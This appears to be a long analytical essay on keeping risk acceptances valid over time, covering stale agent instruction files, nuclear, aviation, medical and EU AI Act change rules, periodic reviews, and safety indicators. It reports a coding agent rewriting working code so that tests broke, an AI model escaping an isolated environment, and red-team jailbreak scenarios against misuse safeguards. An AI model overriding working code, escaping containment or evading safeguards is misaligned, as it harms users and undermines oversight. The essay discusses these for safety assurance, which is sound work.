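A coding agent may notice that its context file conflicts with the code and follow the file anyway. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the context file specified one convention and the code consistently used another. They had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex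 CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu trace this to a security measure. Developers train models to prioritize user instructions over text that a tool returns, so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The agent software delivers the context file as an instruction and the existing code as the output of a file-reading tool. The model therefore receives a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" as a command, even though it may only describe how the code looked two years ago.

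*Codified Context* (2026) reports a case in which a specification for a combat system still listed old data fields after developers had moved them to a new system. An agent followed the specification and connected new damage calculations to the deprecated code. The result looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing, during the same session. The project now has a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if someone has changed the code without updating the matching specification.

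Xu and Wu found a simpler remedy. They told the agent, in one sentence added to the user's own instruction file, to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and neither agent rewrote any working code.

That sentence could do harm when the file is right and the code is out of date. One project in Ghimire and Damian's study had banned a user-interface library and was still removing it, having cut its imports from 132 to 74. An agent told to follow existing code would have 74 examples to copy. A person might catch this in the agent's list of inconsistencies, but Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was out of date.

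Neither rule of precedence helps when the file and the code agree. Suppose the online shop's context file contains an instruction to connect to the database through the account that can read and change everything. The instruction matches the code, because every existing component connects this way. An agent that adds the fraud alerts in month 20 will use that account too and find no conflict to report. The team accepted the account's risk because the database had no real customers in it, but neither the file nor the code includes that reason.

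### Checking records with language models

Defenders of decision records can reply that people no longer have to do all the checking themselves, because a language model can compare every accepted record with the current code, perhaps each night. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 980 decision records from 109 GitHub repositories in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*.

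Some records contained several decisions. After removing decisions that teams had rejected or superseded, the researchers had 1,317 left. For each one, a search tool retrieved the five most similar pieces of code. One model judged whether the code complied with the decision, or reported that the code was insufficient to tell. Three other models then reviewed that judgement and gave their own. The researchers checked 305 decisions by hand to measure accuracy.

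The four models were right in 83 to 91 percent of these cases. They were small by current standards, with about 8 to 15 billion parameters, so today's leading models would probably do better when the code contains the answer.

The models had more trouble when the code didn't contain the evidence they needed. At least one model erred in 92 of the 305 cases. Of these, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as cloud settings, and 24 concerned broad principles or intentions. The most accurate model recognised only 69 percent of the decisions that nobody could judge from the code, and gave a definite verdict on the rest without the evidence for one. A checker with access to cloud settings and other operating data could avoid some of these errors.

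But a correct verdict of "complies" doesn't show whether the accepted risk is still acceptable. The shop-finder record would have passed such a check even after the colleague enabled Gemini, because the key was still in the recorded place. The shop's database account would also pass in month 20, since the assistant would still be using the account that the team had approved. A search for violations would miss the danger in both examples, because the engineers had kept to the decision and the danger came from changes in circumstances.

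A model could check the assumptions instead, if somebody had written them down. Given the current number of real customers, it could flag that an account approved when the database had none now gives access to the data of 60,000. Someone with authority over the shop's risks would still have to decide whether that is acceptable, but the life cycle of decision records doesn't require that decision until somebody proposes a new record.

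## The view that a significant change must reopen the decision

In the nuclear, aviation and medical device industries, a company that wants to change an approved product must first work out whether the change affects the reasons for the approval. If it does, the company must justify the product's safety again, and often needs a regulator's permission before making the change. This applies even if nobody suspects that the original decision was wrong. The person making the change has to look for the decisions it might affect. The colleague who enabled Gemini on the shop-finder project had no reason to do that.

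### Tracing the effects of a change

Change impact analysis means tracing which claims, evidence and assumptions a proposed change affects. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid set out a method for doing this with a safety case. British safety standards already required operators to keep their safety cases up to date, but gave little advice on how. Most safety cases were long texts in which an engineer could not easily see which claim relied on which test, and many did not state their assumptions.

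The method uses a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim has links down to the narrower claims or evidence that support it, and links sideways to the context and assumptions under which it holds. When something changes, the engineer takes five steps:

1. Recognise that something challenges the safety case. This may be a new design, but also a new regulation, operating data that contradict an estimate, or people using the system differently.
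2. Find the element in the diagram that the challenge concerns and put a cross through it.
3. Follow the links from that element to everything it might affect.
4. Decide how to repair the argument, for example by changing the design, finding new evidence or restricting how people may use the system.
5. Rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downward, until every claim rests on evidence again.

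In the third step, a false assumption usually casts doubt on more claims than a failed test does. Doubtful evidence weakens the claims above it that rely on it. A false assumption also weakens the claims below, because narrower claims inherit the context of the broader one. In a safety case for the shop finder, enabling Gemini would cast doubt on every claim made under the old context, including the claim that the daily quota limits the cost, because a quota on map requests does not limit Gemini charges.

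The links show only what a change might affect, so an engineer has to decide which of those elements it actually affects. Kelly and McDermid suggest that engineers record their reason whenever they decide there is "no impact", because if they are wrong, they will miss any effects further along the chain.

Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. To support the claim that it does, an analysis of the code put the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool, which undermines the 2.7-second figure and possibly the five-second claim above it. The tests still support the five-second claim, so the engineers could choose not to redo the analysis and accept a weaker argument. Kelly and McDermid think rerunning the analysis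 on a corrected tool is probably the best option. The diagram also shows that the analysis assumes correct timings for the computer's instructions, which must still be true when the engineers repeat it. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they have to restate the claim about the analysis, but the five-second claim can stay as it is. The gap between 2.9 and 5 seconds absorbs the change, like a car's crumple zone, before it reaches the claims higher up.

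All of this starts only after somebody has recognised the challenge, and Kelly and McDermid say that recognising it can be extremely difficult. In their example, a safety case assumes that drivers act on a warning buzzer in British train cabs. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, which would make the assumption false even though no engineer has changed the train. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) warn that an assumption valid in one context may fail in another, as happened when the Ariane 5 rocket flew with software from Ariane 4.

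The analysis also takes a lot of work. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the research literature, found that companies still did this work by hand and made errors, while the published methods flagged more elements than a change affected. Requiring a full analysis of every replaced valve would create too much paperwork for licensees, so regulators use a quicker test to decide which changes need a full review.

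### Four tests for which changes count

| Rule | Who applies the test | Which changes count | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 (US nuclear plants) | The plant's operator | Changes that meet any of eight criteria, such as more than a minimal rise in accident frequency | The operator needs a licence amendment before making the change |
| 14 CFR 21.101 (US aircraft designs) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Changes the FAA finds significant | The changed and affected parts must meet current standards, with some exceptions |
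| Substantial modification (EU AI Act, high-risk systems) | The provider, or whoever modifies the system | Changes not planned in the original assessment that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose | The system needs a new conformity assessment |
| Predetermined change control plans (US medical devices) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan, and the manufacturer checks each change against it | Changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer needs a new FDA submission, while changes within the plan can go ahead |

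The nuclear rule has the most detailed criteria, and eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* lists eight. Four cover changes that would cause a "more than minimal" increase in how often an accident or an equipment malfunction may happen, or in how bad the consequences would be. Two cover changes that could create an accident of a different type from any in the plant's safety report, or a malfunction with a different result. Another applies when a change exceeds or alters a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last covers a change in the calculation method, because an operator could otherwise make a plant look safer by choosing a more favourable formula.

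If a change meets none of the criteria, the operator can make it without asking. It must keep a written evaluation of why no amendment was necessary and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. The NRC has accepted an industry method as an alternative to the eight criteria since June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

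The criterion on new types of accident is probably the most useful one for software, because teams seldom have reliable estimates of how likely an accident is. For the owner of a published Maps key, a stranger reading private files is a different type of accident from an unwanted bill. An engineer can recognise that difference without estimating how likely the new accident is.

Even a detailed test can miss a relevant change. In *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), a letter on the draft of the current nuclear rule, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave the example of a vent that lets operators open the containment building before the pressure inside reaches the point of failure. The vent leaves the design limit unchanged but weakens the building as a barrier. The committee wanted the criterion to cover any likely reduction in the margin between the design limit and the point of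 failure. The text in force in 2026 still mentions only the design limit.

The aviation rule applies when a manufacturer modifies an aircraft type that the FAA has already certified. If the FAA finds the change not significant, the manufacturer can show compliance with older standards. This saves a great deal of work and allows a design to stay in production for decades under the rules of its early years. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a type it had first approved in 1967. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used for certification are no longer valid. The FAA must also consider each change together with all earlier relevant changes to the design. Of the four rules, this one comes closest to directly testing whether the conditions of the original acceptance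 still hold.

The EU's AI Act applies its test to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. A company that buys a hiring tool and substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

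The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. On that timetable, no provider has to repeat a conformity assessment under the Act in December 2026. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines, and chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

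The Commission's guidelines contain a separate numerical test for general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger because a company can remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of that amount.

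The Act also gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone. Except for systems that public authorities use, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A provider might put off an improvement, even one that would make the system safer, to stay outside the rules. Any test that makes changes more burdensome can have this effect.

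The FDA's change control plans reduce that problem by moving the review earlier. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to its intended use. AI software may need frequent retraining, so in 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, assesses their risks, and states how it will test each one and what results would be good enough. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new hospitals as long as the program still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that also looked for tumours would be outside the plan. The manufacturer and the FDA have to agree on what counts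 as acceptable before the manufacturer has a finished update to defend.

### OpenAI's update conditions and stage reviews

OpenAI has written down when it will revisit a risk decision, partly because of the EU duties for general-purpose models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company meets those duties and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable. Severe risks include incidents that kill more than 50 people or do a billion dollars of damage. The justification must include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The shop-finder record had no such written list of assumptions.

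OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment for a model covered by the EU Act, and update its safety report as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. The example of a new use or integration would cover a case like Google's, where the danger came from connecting two services.

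OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exception sensibly measures change since the last update rather than the last check, so small gains can add up to a material change, though OpenAI itself decides what is material in each case. The second is harder to defend on safety grounds, since customers may go on using the older model long after its successor is released.

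*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that teams should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

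*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that under OpenAI's guidelines a colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing all affected runs at once. This is stricter in one respect than the nuclear rule, which makes an operator hold back a proposed change until it has permission but doesn't make it shut down the plant in the meantime. OpenAI's guideline suspends the existing acceptance while people find out whether it still holds. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

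In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applied the same idea to changes in how a model is used. The company had tightened its requirements after one of its research models broke out of an isolated environment in July. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research in isolation, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

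The model may not change when staff first use it, but it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the context "The model runs in isolation" has become false, along with any claim that relied on it. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on evidence about the model's own behaviour. Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it tends to act. OpenAI also tests how easily people can monitor the model.

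A review at each stage is hard to overlook, because someone has to give the staff access. But it doesn't cover gradual changes within a stage, such as employees trusting a model with increasingly sensitive work. OpenAI monitors all staff use of its frontier models, but monitoring for bad behaviour would not necessarily reveal that the model's role had expanded.

### Twelve small changes

The main objection to all these tests is that a system can change greatly without any single change being significant. Suppose a company reviews a change only if it raises the risk of an accident by at least 10 percent. Its engineers make twelve changes, each of which raises the risk by 8 percent:

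| Change | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the version originally accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 4 | 8% | 36% |
| 8 | 8% | 85% |
| 12 | 8% | 152% |

The increases multiply, so after twelve changes the risk is 1.08 to the twelfth power, or about 2.5, times the original. No single change has reached the threshold, so the company has reviewed none of them. A team can also deliberately avoid a review by splitting a 17 percent change into two of 8 percent.

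The objection came up when the NRC rewrote its rule in 1999. According to NRC (1999), the commissioners had asked for a rule that allowed "minimal" increases in risk, meaning increases somewhat larger than negligible. The staff proposed counting an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10 percent of the remaining margin to the regulatory limit and also stayed within a guideline value for that type of accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found too little justification for the 10 percent figure. One member, Graham Wallis, added that a series of such steps would eventually reduce the margin to practically nothing. He suggested that the NRC might as well say openly that the rule allowed plants to approach the limits at a manageable rate.

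With invented numbers, suppose an accident would expose people nearby to a radiation dose of 5 units and the limit is 25. The first change may use up 10 percent of the 20-unit gap, which raises the dose to 7. Each later change may use up 10 percent of the remaining gap, so the second may add 1.8 units. After twelve changes of the maximum size, the dose is about 19.4, nearly four times the original. The dose never exceeds 25, because each change can use up only a tenth of the gap that is left.

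The industry's proposal for accident frequency had nothing comparable to slow the growth from repeated changes. It would have counted a change as minimal if it raised the estimated frequency by no more than 10 percent from its level before that change. Twelve successive increases of 10 percent would more than triple the frequency.

Some members of the advisory committee thought that the guideline value gave enough protection. They have a point where the limit is a good one, since a plant that stays below it is as safe as the regulator requires. Wallis replied in effect that engineers keep a margin below limits because their predictions are uncertain, and that using up the margin makes sense only once the predictions have improved. He knew of no argument that they had. Most software teams are in a weaker position than either side, because nobody has set a limit for them.

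### Measuring from the accepted version

The usual reply to the objection is to compare each new version with the one originally accepted. In the example, the second change would then bring the total increase to 17 percent and force a review.

The four regulatory tests differ in how they treat earlier changes. The nuclear rule compares a change with the plant's safety report "as updated", which includes changes the operator has approved for itself since the last update. The baseline therefore moves with every change, and the objection applies fully except where a fixed limit stops the increase. The aviation rule requires the FAA to take earlier changes into account. FDA guidance from 2017 tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared, even if they have made several smaller changes since. The EU's definition refers to the initial conformity assessment.

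Measuring from the accepted version takes more work. If the company accepts the higher risk after the second change and measures from there, it will hold another review after the fourth change, the sixth and so on, for a total of six. It may still end up with 2.5 times the original risk. Someone will have agreed to each increase, but each reviewer will have seen a rise of only about 17 percent. To prevent this, the company can show the original figure at every review and set a ceiling on the total risk. A ceiling of twice the original risk would narrowly allow the ninth change and stop the tenth.

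A team can do this only if its records describe the accepted version in enough detail for a later engineer to compare it with the current one. For the online shop's database account, the team would have had to record in month 1 that one component used the account, that it could read and change everything, and that the database held no real customers' data. Nygard's rule against editing old decision records would preserve that description. Engineers who keep rewriting a safety case to match the current system can lose the description unless they also save the old versions.

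The record must also show how the team estimated the risk. If the first figure was an engineer's guess and the latest comes from two years of incident reports, the difference may reflect the method more than the system. The team would then have to re-estimate the risk of both versions by the same method. The team also needs a list of every change since the risk was accepted, including those it judged insignificant, with its reasons. The nuclear rule requires operators to keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, but records of changes to procedures for only five years. An engineer comparing a twenty-year-old plant with its original approval might therefore find records of every new pump but few of how the operators' work had changed.

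Percentages can also mislead when the original risk was very small. Wallis asked whether even a 1,000 percent increase might count as minimal for a part with very little importance to safety. The risk to the shop's real customers was zero in month 1, so no percentage can describe the later increase. An absolute limit would work better, such as "This acceptance covers a database with no real customers."

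If the record had included that line, the engineer adding the refund tool in month 4 would have had a reason to stop, because the database held 300 customers. But those customers had signed up since month 1 without anyone changing the software, and a test that runs only when an engineer proposes a change could not have flagged the first customer at signup.

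## The view that risk acceptances should expire or be monitored

The online shop could have noticed its first real customer in two ways. It could have set an end date on its acceptance of the database account, so that someone had to review the account again even if no engineer had changed it. Or a program could have counted the real customers and raised an alarm at the first one. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long used review dates. Alarms tied to individual claims in a safety case are newer and draw heavily on work on aircraft and self-driving cars.

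### Reviews with a due date

British nuclear site licences require the operator to review its safety cases periodically. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a full review about every ten years. *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), ONR's guide for its inspectors, describes what the review involves. The operator's staff walk through the plant to check that the equipment matches the safety case. They reconsider whether the list of possible faults is complete, compare the plant with modern standards, and look for ageing parts and lost expertise. They also have to judge whether the plant can run safely for the next ten years.

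The review also covers conditions that people may have forgotten. Some licences were based on the assumption that certain arrangements would continue, such as shared facilities for keeping records of workers' radiation doses. ONR wants the operator to confirm that these arrangements still exist or that it has replaced them adequately. *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), asks operators to reassess any accepted exemptions from technical codes, which are in effect recorded risk acceptances.

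The IAEA chose the ten-year interval between full reviews by judgement. Within that time, it expects changes in standards, technology, staff and the plant's surroundings, and small modifications may add up to something unsafe. A longer interval could delay the discovery of problems, and people who remember the previous review might leave. The IAEA allows up to three years for a full review, and reviewers ignore new information after an agreed cut-off date, so ONR also expects shorter reviews every one to three years. These consider the combined effect of all modifications, including those that are insignificant alone.

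The safety case for an offshore oil and gas installation must be reviewed at least every five years. According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), the operator should systematically examine the safety case's basic assumptions. Inspectors may ask, for example, whether the number of people on board has changed or whether the assumed weather extremes are still right. Chemical plants and fuel depots that hold large quantities of dangerous substances follow a similar rule, and the regulation *Review of safety reports* also requires an earlier review if an accident, new knowledge or a planned modification justifies it.

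| Sites | Usual longest gap between full reviews | What the operator sends the regulator | How the regulator can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | Ten years | The findings and a programme of improvements | It can order the operator to cease operation |
| Offshore installations | Five years | A summary within 28 days | It can suspend the safety case if it rejects revisions that it ordered |
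| Major-hazard sites onshore | Five years | A revised report, or written notice that nothing needed revising | It must prohibit operation if safety measures are seriously deficient |

Passing a review can look like an extension of the original approval. World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B cleared for continued operation* reports that one ten-year review allowed the power station to keep generating until 2025. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) finds a review inadequate, it can order another one, demand specific improvements or, at the extreme, shut the plant.

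None of these safety cases lapses automatically when its review is due. The offshore guide describes a safety case as lasting for the lifetime of the installation. The law requires the review, but the old acceptance stands and the operator can continue unless a regulator intervenes. The periodic shutdowns of power reactors come closer to forcing a safety case to be reopened. ONR's *LC15 Periodic Review* (2019) describes safety case reviews carried out while a reactor is shut down, before ONR consents to a restart, so the reactor stays off until the review is finished.

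### How often to review

A software team can estimate its own review interval. Suppose a team lets an AI assistant run commands on a test machine without supervision, on the assumption that the model loses its way after a few steps. Eventually a new version of the model will make that assumption false. Let λ be the average number of times a year that the assumption fails, and L the expected loss per year while it is false and nobody has noticed. A review costs c, and the team holds one every T years.

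1. Reviews cost the team c/T a year.
2. The chance that the assumption fails between two reviews is about λT. On average it fails halfway through the interval and goes unnoticed for T/2. The expected loss is therefore about λT × L × T/2 per interval, or λLT/2 per year.
3. The total cost per year is about c/T + λLT/2. Its derivative with respect to T is −c/T² + λL/2, which is zero when T = √(2c/λL).

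Suppose a review costs 20,000 dollars, the assumption fails once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and an unnoticed failure costs 400,000 dollars a year. The best interval is about 0.45 years, or 5.4 months:

| Time between reviews | Reviews, per year | Expected loss, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $240,000 | $8,300 | $248,300 |
| 3 months | $80,000 | $25,000 | $105,000 |
| 5.4 months | $44,700 | $44,700 | $89,400 |
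| 12 months | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

If the supplier releases models faster and λ rises to 2, the best interval falls to about 2.7 months. The interval only halves when the failure rate quadruples, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of that rate.

The approximation works only if λT is small. For a ten-year interval with λ = 0.5, it gives a loss of $1 million a year, although the loss can't exceed $400,000. The error is modest at the intervals above. If the failure rate is constant and the team restores the assumption as soon as a review finds it false, an exact calculation gives 5.8 months instead of 5.4, and 3.2 months instead of 2.7.

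Teams rarely know λ, because most will have seen a given kind of assumption fail once or twice, if ever. But the total cost changes slowly near its minimum. If the true rate is four times the team's estimate, the team will review half as often as it should, and by the same approximation its total cost will be only 25 percent above the minimum. Setting an interval from a rough guess at λ is therefore much better than setting none.

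The formula also shows why monitoring is attractive. Suppose the team replaces its review with an automated test that gives the model twenty long tasks and counts how many it finishes, at a cost of 50 dollars a run. The best interval is then about eight days, and the total cost falls from 89,400 dollars a year to about 4,500. These figures hold only if the test detects the same failures a careful reviewer would.

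### From a measurement to a required action

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to tie measurements to their safety cases. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each of these measurements, called safety performance indicators, is tied to a specific claim and has a limit that shows when the claim may be false. The values come from observing the product in use.

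*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) is stricter, treating the associated claim as falsified once the measurement crosses the limit. A number on an ordinary dashboard can turn red without anyone knowing what follows, but with such an indicator engineers know which claim has failed. They can then use Kelly and McDermid's method to trace which other claims they have to repair.

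Some of Britain's older reactors worked under a limit like this. Their cores were made of graphite bricks, which crack with age. Nuclear Engineering International reported that EDF Energy found three cracked bricks in one Hunterston B reactor in 2015, a year after finding two in its twin. The safety case allowed cracking in up to 20 percent of the core, and how long each reactor could run depended on what inspectors found at each shutdown. In 2018 inspectors found more cracks in one Hunterston reactor than the limit then in force allowed. The reactor stayed off for more than two years, until ONR accepted a new safety case with a higher limit.

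The online shop could have done the same on a small scale. In month 1 it claims that a mistake by the assistant can't harm a customer. This is true as long as the database holds only invented orders, so the indicator is the number of orders paid for with a real card, and the limit is zero. A program checks the number every hour. When the first customer buys something in month 2, the number reaches one and the claim becomes false. The program then makes the assistant's account read-only and notifies the manager who signed the acceptance.

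The manager now has to decide whether to give the assistant an account with narrower permissions or accept the risk again under a new condition, for example that the shop has fewer than 100 customers and backs up its data daily. An early alarm limits the harm from the false assumption and reaches the team before other components depend on the current account.

### Safety cases that change with the system

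Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed managing an entire safety case this way. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* describes this as a cycle, with an example from aviation. Engineers identify where the safety case is uncertain, monitor the system and its surroundings for data on those points, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and change the system or the safety case in response.

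*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts this approach with the traditional view that engineers should seldom update a safety argument. On that view, an argument that needed updating after the system entered service had been invalid from the start, so an engineer who proposed a revision was also criticising whoever wrote the original. A revision carries less blame if everyone expects the safety case to change.

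Cârlan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They combined safety performance indicators with arguments that a computer can partly check for consistency, and used the method on a safety case about whether a model could help with cyberattacks. When a new test result contradicts a claim, the system flags the parts of the argument that people need to revise.

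Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also recommend linking claims to live measurements and explain why AI makes this more urgent. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, so the system it is running may no longer be the one it assessed. The company may also lack access to the measurements it needs, because the supplier has them.

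These works are mainly designs and worked examples. They explain how a company could connect a measurement to a claim, but provide little evidence on whether companies act on a breached limit when doing so would be expensive.

### Signposts

An indicator that measures whether an assumption is true can give a warning only after the assumption has failed. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for earlier warning, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions their plan depends on and identify those that could plausibly fail during the plan's timeframe. For each one, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption becoming more vulnerable. They also plan shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its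 failure.

For the shop, a signpost would be the marketing team setting a launch date. The database would still hold only invented orders at that point, so the acceptance would still be sound, but everyone would know when it would stop being sound. A hedging action would be to set up a narrower account before the launch. For the published Maps keys, a company could have watched for any request to use an AI service on the cloud project. Signposts take more imagination than indicators, because someone has to work out how an assumption might fail, but they give the team time to act before anyone is exposed to the risk.

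### A deployment that depends on measured risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of continuous monitoring for an AI assistant. The developer in the example has a model that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm, and relies on safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and banning accounts. The safety case's main claim is that the assistant adds less than a set amount of risk.

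To estimate that risk, the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. A mathematical model then converts this time into risk. The safeguards make each dangerous answer take longer to get, so more attackers give up or run out of time. The model multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the damage from a successful attempt. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

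In an invented example, there are ten attempts a year, and each success does a billion dollars of damage. Without the assistant, 0.1 percent of attempts succeed. An unprotected assistant raises that to 1 percent, and one with safeguards raises it to 0.2 percent. The unprotected assistant therefore adds an expected 90 million dollars of damage a year, and the protected one adds 10 million. If the limit is 20 million, the developer may release only the protected version.

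An estimate made before release can go out of date because many more people look for weaknesses after release. The developer therefore keeps the red team working throughout the deployment and lets it search the internet and buy working attacks on black markets. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to correct the problem, normally by improving the safeguards or, as a last resort, by restricting access to the assistant.

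To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. The risk rises gradually because amateurs need months of work to carry out an attack. In the simulation, the risk took three months to reach the limit. The safety case gives the developer a month to respond after identifying the rising risk, which leaves about two months to discover the jailbreak.

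This approach combines monitoring with a rolling expiry date. Every evaluation has to show that the risk will stay below the limit for at least another month, and without that result the developer has no basis for continuing as before. By comparison, the nuclear guide calls for operators to demonstrate safety for the next ten years.

The three-month figure depends on example inputs and debatable assumptions. One assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, but news of a working method could attract more attackers and shorten the delay. Clymer and colleagues describe the risk model as a toy with very uncertain inputs, and the month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer needs. They say a month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. For such threats, the developer would have to find weaknesses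 before release or be able to restrict access almost immediately. The only evidence in the safety case that the developer will respond in time is the developer's own procedures.

### Renewal as a formality

People who have sat through annual compliance reviews will expect most renewals to become routine, and British practice gives them some support. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator does not accept or assess the five-yearly reviews, but acknowledges the summary and considers whether to inspect. If a review changes nothing, the operator of a major-hazard site can complete it by informing the authority in writing. The Chemical Engineer's *COMAaaaargH! COMAH Reports Gone Wrong* notes that some sites delay the five-yearly updates of their hazard studies or never complete them.

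The review formula can show how much careless renewals cost. Suppose each review has only a 50% chance of finding that the assumption is false. A failure then goes unnoticed for an average of one and a half intervals, three times as long as when reviews always find the problem. In the example of the unsupervised assistant, this raises the expected loss at the 5.4-month interval from 44,700 to 134,200 dollars a year. Reviewing more often helps, but even at the best interval for careless reviews, losses and review costs total about 155,000 dollars a year. A thorough review that costs twice as much and always finds the problem would bring that total down to about 126,000. By the same approximation, the thorough review is the better buy until it costs three times as much as the careless one.

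A team can make careless renewal harder by using independent reviewers. The offshore guide suggests reviewers who don't maintain the safety case, and the IAEA recommends outside experts where they would be more impartial than staff. For a software team, a colleague from another project could check each assumption against the running system and write down what she looked at. A specific entry, such as "Database contains 60,000 customers, checked 3 May", is harder to write without checking than "Still acceptable".

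Automatic lapse deters neglect, but it can also lead to careless renewals. If the shop's account stops working at midnight because nobody renewed it, the refund tool stops too, and the engineer on call will probably renew the account without reading anything. A short, one-time extension would keep the tool running overnight and still leave an end date. Firebase's postponable block on unverified apps works roughly like this.

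Switching off some systems doesn't remove the danger. ONR points out that a store of radioactive waste is still hazardous when nobody is operating it. Its operator has to consider how long a replacement would take to build, so that work can begin before the old store becomes unfit. The same applies to software that a hospital or a payment network can't do without. Because nobody will switch that software off when its risk acceptance expires, the expiry should oblige someone to fund and schedule the replacement.

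### Too many alarms

Monitoring has the opposite weakness, because it can raise alarms so often that people start to ignore them. Suppose a company attaches an indicator to each of its 200 recorded acceptances and checks them daily. If each indicator gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days, the staff receive 730 false alarms a year. If one assumption in ten really fails each year, they also receive 20 genuine alarms. Fewer than 3 percent of all alarms are then real, and anyone who investigates them will soon learn to expect nothing. Kelly and McDermid give a similar example of drivers who cancel a warning buzzer without thinking.

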